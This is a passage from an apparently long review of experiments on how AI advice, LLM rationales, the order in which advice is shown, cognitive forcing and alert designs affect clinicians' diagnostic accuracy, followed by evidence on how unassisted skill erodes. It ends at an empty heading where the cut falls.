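Without AI, clinicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. AI assistance raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points across the four displays. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with an LLM rationale. Zewe writes in MIT's account of the research, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". But the 8.1-point difference could be due to chance, as Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes. The interval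 for the rationale's effect, compared with the prediction alone, runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so the rationale may have done harm and is unlikely to have helped much.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice because they check it against what they know. This may be true, but the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy, so they could drop by at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay participants started at almost 70%. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would also count as unaffected, because she was wrong both times.

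The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. They called a participant "deferential" if that person was right on some of the cases the AI got right and on none of the cases it got wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

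This measure of deference is flawed because it can count people as deferential even if they ignore the AI. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each case. If the AI is wrong on two cases, she will miss both 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) and usually count as deferential. The same flaw affects the team's finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice, because weaker participants are more likely to miss the cases on which the AI is wrong, whether or not it influences them.

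The LLM rationales seemed to improve how well physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 with LLM rationales and 0.08 without AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit also appeared when the AI was wrong. This could matter in practice because a doctor who knows she may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist. However, the correlation appears to compare physicians with one another. If so, it means that more accurate physicians were more confident, but not necessarily that each physician knew which of her own diagnoses to doubt.

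### AI before or after the user's own judgement

Xu and colleagues also varied when the advice appeared. Half of the participants made a diagnosis, then saw the AI output and could change their answer. The other half saw the output together with the photograph, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the output hidden. Everyone decided twice and had seen the same information by the end.

Showing the AI first made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The gap was 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 among physicians, and either could be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, however, showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The main evidence for this in the results is the share of deferential participants, which was 8.4 points higher on average among lay people who saw the AI first. That difference could also be due to chance. Among physicians,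 the largest increase was 19.0 points, in the group given LLM rationales.

That increase is the study's most worrying result for clinicians, because it suggests that a fluent rationale can influence even physicians if they read it before forming an opinion. But the study spread 153 physicians over eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point increase amounts to roughly four physicians. Xu and colleagues call the finding "clear evidence" for asking the clinician to judge first, which is too strong for such a small sample.

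However, Spitzer and colleagues cite an earlier trial with simulated patients in which family doctors became more accurate when they received diagnostic suggestions before forming a hypothesis, but gained little from later suggestions. Early advice can bring to mind a disease the doctor would have missed, but the same influence makes early wrong advice dangerous.

### Step-by-step rationales and lists of diagnoses

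Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the format of an LLM's explanation affects specialists' diagnoses. In late 2025, they recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and one or two scans, and typed each diagnosis as free text. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses or a step-by-step rationale.

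The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes, so its accuracy differed between formats. In the table, "followed" means the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or as the first item on its list. The ranges reflect whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct.

| Format | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
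|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists did best with the step-by-step rationale, beating those given only a diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues infer that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures don't support this for the comparison with the diagnosis-only group, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often in both groups. Radiologists given the rationale also followed right advice slightly more often when the rationale was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), the opposite of what one would expect if they had been checking the steps closely.

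Part of the advantage probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. If no radiologist would have solved the extra case alone and 90% followed the advice, that case would add 4.5 points to the group's accuracy, more than half of the 7.2-point difference.

The researchers tried to remove this effect in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step rationale as with the bare diagnosis. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's answers and explanations were equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step rationales, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with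 the bare diagnosis. These high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of the remaining cases, so the second analysis provides little evidence about resistance to wrong advice.

When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, radiologists gave that first diagnosis as their answer at least 63% of the time. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases, and in three of them the right one was second. A list might be expected to encourage doctors to consider several diagnoses, which they learn to do so that they don't settle on one too early.

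Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five diagnoses gives a false sense that nothing is missing. That could explain why radiologists failed to think of a diagnosis outside the list, but not why they preferred the first item to the second. The order may have steered them, but the experiment did not test this, which would have required showing the same five diagnoses in a different order. The cases in which the AI was wrong also differed between formats and may have been harder in the list group.

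### Explanations that are right about a wrong diagnosis

In the radiology experiment, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations were wrong whenever its diagnosis was wrong. Some other systems can give a medically sound explanation with a wrong diagnosis, and an earlier experiment suggests this combination is especially misleading.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, and with both. The suggestion was wrong 30% of the time. Three radiologists scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of it was medically correct.

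Written explanations alone led participants to rely too much on the AI. Adding a heat map reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful explanation. For example, if the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right shoulder, the reader has a reason to doubt the text.

The same kind of explanation can help in one case and mislead in the next, depending on how it scored and whether the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, a poor explanation helped participants notice the error, while a good one led them to agree with the AI. Poor explanations also made participants less accurate when the suggestion was right. So the quality of an explanation helps people judge the advice only if correct advice comes with better explanations than wrong advice.

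LLM rationales can easily fail this condition. In the dermatology experiments, GPT-4V rarely cited features that weren't in the photograph, but it often cited ambiguous ones, as it did when arguing that the irregular mole was a melanoma. Such a rationale can lead to the wrong conclusion even when very little in it is false.

### Experiments in which specialists gained

In an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley and colleagues cite in defence of explanations, radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's predictions came with heat maps than with predictions alone, and the heat maps helped whether the predictions were right or wrong.

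The difference in task may explain why these heat maps worked and those in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did not. A lesion has a specific location, so a radiologist can check the area the map highlights. The cause of respiratory failure has no single location, and the hospital clinicians had less practice reading X-rays. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research that fits this account, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the advice easier than accepting it blindly.

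But specialists don't always benefit from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the second increase could be due to chance. The review rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. Some of those eight don't bear on clinicians' decisions, since one tested people without medical expertise and another only surveyed clinicians' opinions.

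Dermatologists gained somewhat more from explanations designed to resemble their own reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity for 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. A hospital that introduced these explanations because of the average gain might make a quarter of its dermatologists less accurate, although some of the individual changes were probably random.

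An earlier experiment with the same approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust in the system. According to Xu and colleagues, it found no significant gain in accuracy over AI without explanations. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners explanations of lung diagnoses as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. They trusted the highlighted text most, but their accuracy did not differ reliably between formats. There was almost no room for a difference, since they were right more than 95% of the time even when the AI was less reliable.

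### Expertise, error rates and real patients

The dermatology study is weak evidence that experts, unlike novices, resist bad explanations, because its physicians got so few diagnoses right unassisted. The published evidence is still often summarised that way. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), for example, describes those physicians as more resilient than the lay participants. The radiologists who followed the first item on GPT-4's list had more than twice as much experience as those physicians and were working in their own specialty. Expertise probably helps most when clinicians can check the specific claim, as with a suspected lesion on an X-ray.

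The AI in all of these experiments also made far more errors than a hospital would accept from software in clinical use. It was wrong in about a fifth of cases in the physicians' dermatology task and three in ten in Kayser and colleagues' study. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, a biased model made the predictions in half of the cases shown with AI. Participants therefore had more reason to read explanations carefully than clinicians using accurate software would.

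Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists may become the best format as models grow more accurate, since following the first item would then do less harm. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in their experiment, so an explanation could have raised radiologists' scores merely by persuading them to follow the model, without helping them catch its errors.

The participants also worked without patients. The radiologists had no time limit, so they could read every rationale in full, and the physicians in the dermatology study couldn't ask how long a rash had been there. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a more realistic design, in which doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive care unit and reviewed the patient's data. A member of the research team playing the bedside nurse then asked them what fluids and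 blood pressure drugs to give over the next hour, so they had to weigh the AI's recommendation and its explanation while somebody waited for an answer.

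## Designs that make the clinician judge before or against the system

Designers can also change when a clinician sees advice, or what she has to do first. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for interface steps that make the user think before accepting advice. Medicine used similar steps long before AI, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", when a doctor stops to ask what else could explain the symptoms.

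The table lists five designs. The first is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen.

| Design | Steps | Fault it should cure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | The clinician records an answer, sees the output, then keeps or changes her answer | Anchoring | An extra step in every case, and right advice arrives after she has made up her mind |
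| Second reader | She reads the whole image, marks appear, and she looks again | Inattention to unmarked areas | A second look, and often more false alarms |
| On request or after a delay | She studies the case, then clicks a button or waits for the output | Passive acceptance | Waiting, and no benefit from advice she doesn't request |
| Evaluative AI | She names a possible diagnosis, sees evidence for and against it, tries others and decides | Passive acceptance | Mental effort, and no verdict even when the software's would be right |
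| Selective advice | She reads the case, and output appears only under set conditions, such as disagreement | Inattention caused by too many alerts, and harm from unsure advice | She may take silence as reassurance |

### One scan, three designs

Suppose a radiologist reading a screening mammogram notices a small dense area in the left breast. She thinks it is probably overlapping normal tissue, but the software gives the area a high score for cancer.

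If she has to judge first, she records "no recall" before she sees the score. She then knows what she thought without the software's influence and that the score conflicts with it, but she can't tell whether she missed something or the overlap caused a wrong score.

A selective design can work as a safety net. The clinician first reads the scan without seeing the system's score. If she reports it as normal but the system has flagged a dense area, an alert appears with a box around that area, and she has to confirm or change her report. If she reports the area as suspicious herself, no alert appears.

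With evaluative AI, she selects the dense area and asks about cancer. The screen lists an irregular edge as evidence for it and no change in appearance since her patient's last mammogram as evidence against. She then asks about overlapping tissue and gets another list. The screen never shows which diagnosis the software rates as most likely. If she had overlooked the area, she would have had nothing to ask about, but the safety net would still have flagged it.

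### Cognitive forcing in a nutrition task

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice with a non-clinical experiment. The participants, 199 US adults recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, clicking a button or waiting 30 seconds.

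When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its advice chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the correct one 8% of the time. Under cognitive forcing, participants chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time and the correct one 27% of the time. People with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another.

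Across all questions, accuracy was 56% with immediate advice and 57% with forcing. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right. That loss seems to have offset most of the gain on the questions it got wrong. If people reacted the same way to software that was wrong only once in 20 cases, forcing would make them less accurate overall.

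On a five-point scale, participants in the earlier experiment rated forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64), but not as more difficult. They also gave forcing designs a slightly lower score for wanting to use them often (3.62 versus 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, summarises the experiment more harshly, saying that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, which is more worrying for hospitals that choose software by user survey.

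Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the rate of getting both choices right rose from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, 21 and 17 points respectively.

### Clinician first or AI first

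In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied the question with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional answer.

A red triangle appeared beside a finding whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold are nearly alike, so the gap in how often radiologists reported them measures the triangle's influence. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%. Judging first therefore roughly halved the triangle's influence, from 28 percentage points to 15.

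But the radiologists who judged first barely used the AI. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they revised their own only about 5% of the time, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per X-ray, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate delay.

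Trials with physicians have since tested the same choice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians the written cases from Goh and colleagues' GPT-4 trial. The physicians used a customised GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with theirs, listed the differences and criticised each diagnosis.

Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's output first and 82% when they gave their own judgment before seeing it. The difference of 3.0 percentage points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but on final diagnosis and next steps the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%, while the physicians averaged 75% before seeing its output, so the AI-first group may have done better only by following the AI more.

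In the clinician-first design, GPT-4's second opinion was not fully independent. Physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and GPT-4 tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of cases where it produced its list before receiving a physician's answers. Software could avoid this by running the model on the case alone and hiding the result until the physician has answered.

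Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over Goh and colleagues' trial to the collaborative design. Their physicians' experience with generative AI may also have contributed, since only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of the clinician-first group's gain may come from looking at the case twice. Scores for final diagnosis and next steps in the clinician-first group rose in 36% of cases after the AI's comments and fell in 8%.

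The most direct test of whether judging first protects against a failing system had discouraging results. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

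Judging first did not improve accuracy. In the last ten recordings, where all the advice was wrong, participants who judged first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. The published averages and standard deviations imply an interval of roughly −2 to 27 points for that 13-point gap, so the result is not good evidence that judging first does harm, but it is hard to reconcile with a large protective effect.

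The participants' unassisted answers did not get worse as the AI failed, but the participants became less confident in them. Many apparently had the right answer and gave it up. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

The veterinary radiologists held on to their answers too firmly, and the heart-sound participants not firmly enough. A likely reason is how much each group trusted its own judgement. The radiologists were working in their specialty with a median of nine years' experience, while the heart-sound participants rated their own listening skills as average and had just read that the AI was 96% accurate. Recording an opinion first preserves it for comparison, but doesn't give a doctor a reason to believe it. (In the dermatology experiments, too, the order made no detectable difference to final accuracy.)

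### Marks that appear after the first look

In imaging, software that shows its marks while the radiologist reads is called a concurrent reader, and software that shows them afterwards is called a second reader. Second reading should reduce errors of omission, because the radiologist searches the whole image before any mark can distract her.

Having clinicians read a scan before they see the software's findings can work in the narrow sense of finding more disease. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, a 2015 study of CT scans of the bowel, found that using software as a second reader raised experienced readers' sensitivity from 57.5% to 64.4%. Specificity fell from 91% to 89%, a drop that could be due to chance.

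The time that second reading adds is poorly measured. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 European guide, reports that several studies found concurrent reading faster, with only slightly poorer performance. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis of lung scans, estimated that second reading added 78 seconds per scan, but the interval ran from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. It had only two studies of concurrent reading, and that interval ran from about eight minutes saved to about eight minutes added.

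Germany's breast screening programme has tried the safety net on a far larger scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 461,000 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI-supported viewer. The software rated 3,959 of these women's examinations as highly suspicious, but it showed the alert in only 2,233, after a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious.

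Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts and rejected the rest, so they were not simply obeying the system. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, which means about 38% of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with 14% of all women recalled in the AI group. Since two radiologists read each scan, the other radiologist would have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway.

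Scans with an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for scans that the software classed as neither "normal" nor highly suspicious. If each alert added the full 69 seconds, the 2,233 alerts added about 43 hours in total, or 13 minutes per cancer. Forcing readers to wait 30 seconds on every scan would have added more than 2,000 hours.

The AI group's overall detection rate was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no increase in recalls. The study wasn't randomized, though. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and the researchers had to adjust for a higher share of scans tagged "normal" in the AI group. The viewer showed that tag before the radiologist read the scan, so it could offer reassurance early even though its warnings came late. Radiologists who know that an alert will catch their mistakes may also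 search less carefully the first time, and the study can't show whether they did.

### Evidence without a verdict

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed evaluative AI as an alternative to software that recommends an answer and then gives reasons for it. The user chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the software provides evidence for and against each. It may also rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, which partly addresses the worry that the doctor may not think of a diagnosis. But a short list of suggestions can also steer the doctor.

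In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) quantify each piece of evidence using weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

As an invented example, suppose an irregular edge is five times as common in cancers as in harmless areas. With logarithms to base 10, its weight is +0.7. If an unchanged appearance since the last mammogram is one-fifth as common in cancers as in harmless areas, its weight is −0.7. If the two findings are independent, their weights can be added, and the total is zero. The radiologist sees two strong findings pointing in opposite directions, which a single middling score would hide. But a radiologist who knows how common cancer is can add up the weights and work out the software's verdict.

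In Le and colleagues' experiments, this design made decisions more accurate and reduced reliance on the AI, compared with recommendations and with explanations alone. It also caused slightly more under-reliance than recommendations did. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its participants made little use of the evidence, which appeared only when they asked for it, so the design could do little to prevent passive acceptance.

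Both were behavioural experiments, not trials with patients. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to photographs of skin cancer, but only to demonstrate the tool. In Rahdari and colleagues' interviews with 12 clinicians, visual layouts of an AI's reasoning prompted more criticism than a chat did. The same clinicians disliked probabilistic language and layered screens. A display that puts the evidence for each diagnosis behind a separate click would have both if it also showed the weights.

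### Showing uncertainty or withholding advice

The simplest way to warn a clinician about doubtful advice is to show the system's confidence beside it. Buçinca and colleagues tested a display that showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. It did not reliably reduce over-reliance compared with an explanation alone. A confidence figure also can't flag errors that the system makes with high confidence.

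Withholding the advice is a stronger measure. In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, uncertain AI predictions made radiologists less accurate, which is a reason to try it. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran that experiment, has proposed that AI should read the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its output only when they are unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a 2026 conference report, describes the proposal.

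*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, published in October 2026, compared similar arrangements. Radiologists' AUC was 0.830 without AI, 0.840 with it, and 0.843 when the AI's opinion counted only in uncertain cases. The last two figures are too close to rank, but they suggest that a hospital could leave AI out of most readings and keep the benefit. The benefit was small either way, and the AI alone scored higher, at 0.859. *Automation complacency*, a 2025 review by Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, describes an earlier crossover study in which suppressing some of the AI's advice reduced clinicians' errors.

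If only unsure clinicians see the advice, a doctor who is confidently wrong gets no help. The German safety net covers that case because its alert depends on the software's rating of how suspicious the scan is and on the radiologist's report, regardless of how confident she is.

### Friction in a busy clinic

The main objection to all these designs is that busy people will find a way around them. A doctor with a full waiting room can type "unsure" into the box for her own diagnosis and go straight to the AI's. Everett and colleagues' trial supports this objection: six of the 43 physicians in the clinician-first group did not follow the procedure in every case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Everyone in the AI-first group followed the instructions. The participants were paid volunteers with a facilitator on the call and no patients waiting, so the proportion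 who don't follow the procedure would probably be higher in a clinic. Excluding those six, the clinician-first group took 723 seconds per case, about a minute and a half longer than the AI-first group.

Janhonen and colleagues warn that clinicians may experience verification tasks as needless "rubber stamping", which adds to their fatigue. Some may instead ignore the software. *SimClinician* (2025), a paper on testing AI with psychologists, cites research in which physicians under mental strain were more likely to reject algorithmic advice.

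The usual reply is that a hospital can limit the friction to cases where clinician and system disagree, or where the stakes are high. The German alert did this, interrupting a radiologist in fewer than one in 100 examinations. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a rate high enough for people to keep taking alerts seriously.

Software can alert a clinician to a disagreement only if she has already recorded her opinion. A radiologist does that anyway when she files her report. A family doctor deciding whether chest pain needs an ambulance usually writes her notes afterwards, so she would have to record an opinion first for every patient to get an alert for a few. The alert also misses any error that the clinician and the software both make.

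Requiring clinicians to record their own judgment first only in high-stakes cases reduces the extra recording but may add little benefit. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists showed almost no anchoring on the AI's output for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged such a finding, radiologists reported it 67% of the time if they saw the output immediately and 65% if they judged first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. This comparison is tentative because the researchers made it after seeing their main results, but it suggests that experts already think for themselves when an animal's life is at risk.

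Recording doctors' own opinions can also help a hospital detect that an AI has become less accurate, even if no doctor changes her mind. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI's answers got worse while participants' own answers stayed about as accurate as before. Few participants noticed, but a hospital that counted disagreements with the AI across all its doctors could have seen them increase. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a doctor under time pressure to detect such failures.

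## How unassisted skill can be lost and how the loss is measured

A hospital that keeps the answers doctors give before seeing the software's could also check whether those answers get worse over years of working with it. But the doctors know that the software will check each answer a moment later, so a decline could mean that they have lost skill or only that they are taking less care.

### Ability and effort

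Unassisted performance is how well a clinician does a task without the system. It depends on her ability (the best she can do) and her effort that day. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed radiation oncology staff at a North American hospital system through their first year of planning treatments with AI. One experienced specialist told them "My intuition is rusting", which describes a loss of ability, and also "I approve too quickly", which sounds more like a lack of effort. The researchers held interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions with 42 people, but didn't measure how well anyone planned a treatment without AI. The study therefore can't show whether the specialist had lost ability, was making less effort, or both.

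A doctor who has lost skill needs practice and someone to correct her, while one who still has the skill but hurries may need more time per patient, or figures showing how much she misses. In a Polish study, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in fewer of their unassisted colonoscopies after AI was introduced. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that constant use of AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible", which describes effort more than ability.

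At least five mechanisms could lower unassisted performance. The timings in the table are mostly inferences from how each mechanism works, because researchers have barely tested them in clinicians.

| Mechanism | When performance should fall | What should happen after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of practice | After months, and sooner for procedures and calculations than for hand movements | Recovery over weeks or months, as practice resumes |
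| Handing over mental work | At once for the case in hand, over months or years for general knowledge | Recovery only if the clinician relearns what she has forgotten |
| Changed visual search | At once while marks are on the screen, later if it becomes a habit | Immediate recovery from the pull of the marks, slower recovery from a habit |
| Expecting a safety net | At once | Recovery as soon as she knows that nothing will check her work |
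| Fewer errors to learn from | Over years | Little recovery unless someone tells her what she misses |

### Lack of practice

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

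Airline pilots fly all the time, but in modern aircraft computers do much of the flying. To test how much skill these pilots retain, Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and turned off different systems. Only two of the pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows how to move the controls turned off, yet most flew fairly accurately by hand.

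The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing with no significant error. The researchers also secretly gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 said something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

If medicine follows the same pattern, a doctor who relies on AI during colonoscopies would lose her ability to identify an odd-looking patch of bowel sooner than her ability to steer the instrument. But the study of pilots is weaker evidence of skill loss than the 1971 experiment, because nobody had tested the pilots before they got used to automation and there was no comparison group that flew without it. Some of them may never have navigated well.

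The pilots whose thoughts wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following the flight's progress in their daily work and lost the skill as a result. But a pilot whose mind wandered during the test would make errors even with intact skills.

### Handing over mental work

A clinician can do a task every day and still stop doing the thinking it requires. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how this happened to accountants at a Finnish IT services company. For about ten years, they entered details of the company's equipment and other assets into a program that calculated how much value each asset had lost and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced the program with a general accounting system that left most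 of these calculations to the accountants.

The problem became apparent only months later, when the balance sheets didn't add up. The old program had been making an adjustment that the accountants didn't know was necessary. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically", one of them said. They recovered by studying the regulations, copying the old program's forms into spreadsheets, taking courses and paying the program's maker for advice.

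The study's account of skill loss rests on interviews with two accountants and their manager, though it is often cited as a case of forgotten skills. One of the accountants had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose, a situation researchers call never-skilling. The new system also lacked functions that the old one had, which would have caused difficulties even for people who had forgotten nothing.

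*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains how skill loss can reinforce itself. As people rely more on automation, they become complacent, so they pay less attention to what it does, neglect their own skills and check its output less carefully. Workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss, which is a good reason not to measure it by asking them.

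Handing over mental work doesn't always make people worse at it. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. But they also cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to decide what to calculate. An LLM can take over that decision too, so the calculator findings may not apply to it. Margondai and colleagues treat this as an open question.

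### Changed visual search

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, tested how the boxes affect eye movements. Ten novices and 11 experienced staff wore eye-tracking glasses while watching 29 short clips, once with boxes and once without, three weeks apart. Seventeen clips contained one polyp each, and the other 12 contained only false alarms.

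The software marked a polyp with a box after a median of 1.16 seconds. Participants took 2.97 seconds to spot one without the boxes and 2.90 seconds with them, so the early warning made almost no difference to their speed. They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way, but mistook normal bowel for a polyp six times with the boxes and four times without.

Participants' eyes also travelled a shorter distance with the boxes, 233 cm instead of 249 cm. In the clips that contained only false alarms, the distance fell by about 11%, from 369 cm to 330 cm. Troya and colleagues suspect that participants kept their gaze still while waiting for a box to appear. Once a box appeared, it may also have held their gaze. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a paper on mammography, describes a similar effect, in which a mark may lead people to search the area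 around it first and other areas less.

A narrower search could matter because doctors who look more widely tend to find more. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a 2022 review, describes a study of 18 endoscopists (doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera) in which those who looked more at the outer part of the view had higher polyp detection rates. Troya and colleagues' clips were too easy to show whether a narrower search leads to missed polyps, since participants found nearly all the polyps in both conditions. Each participant also saw the boxes in only one session, so the experiment shows how search changes while the software is on, but not how people search without it after months of use.

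If a narrow search became a habit, training might reverse it. *Impact of Reviewing Procedure With Visual Gaze Patterns* (2025) cites research in which trainee surgeons gained more from training that targeted their gaze than from traditional technical training.

### Expecting a safety net

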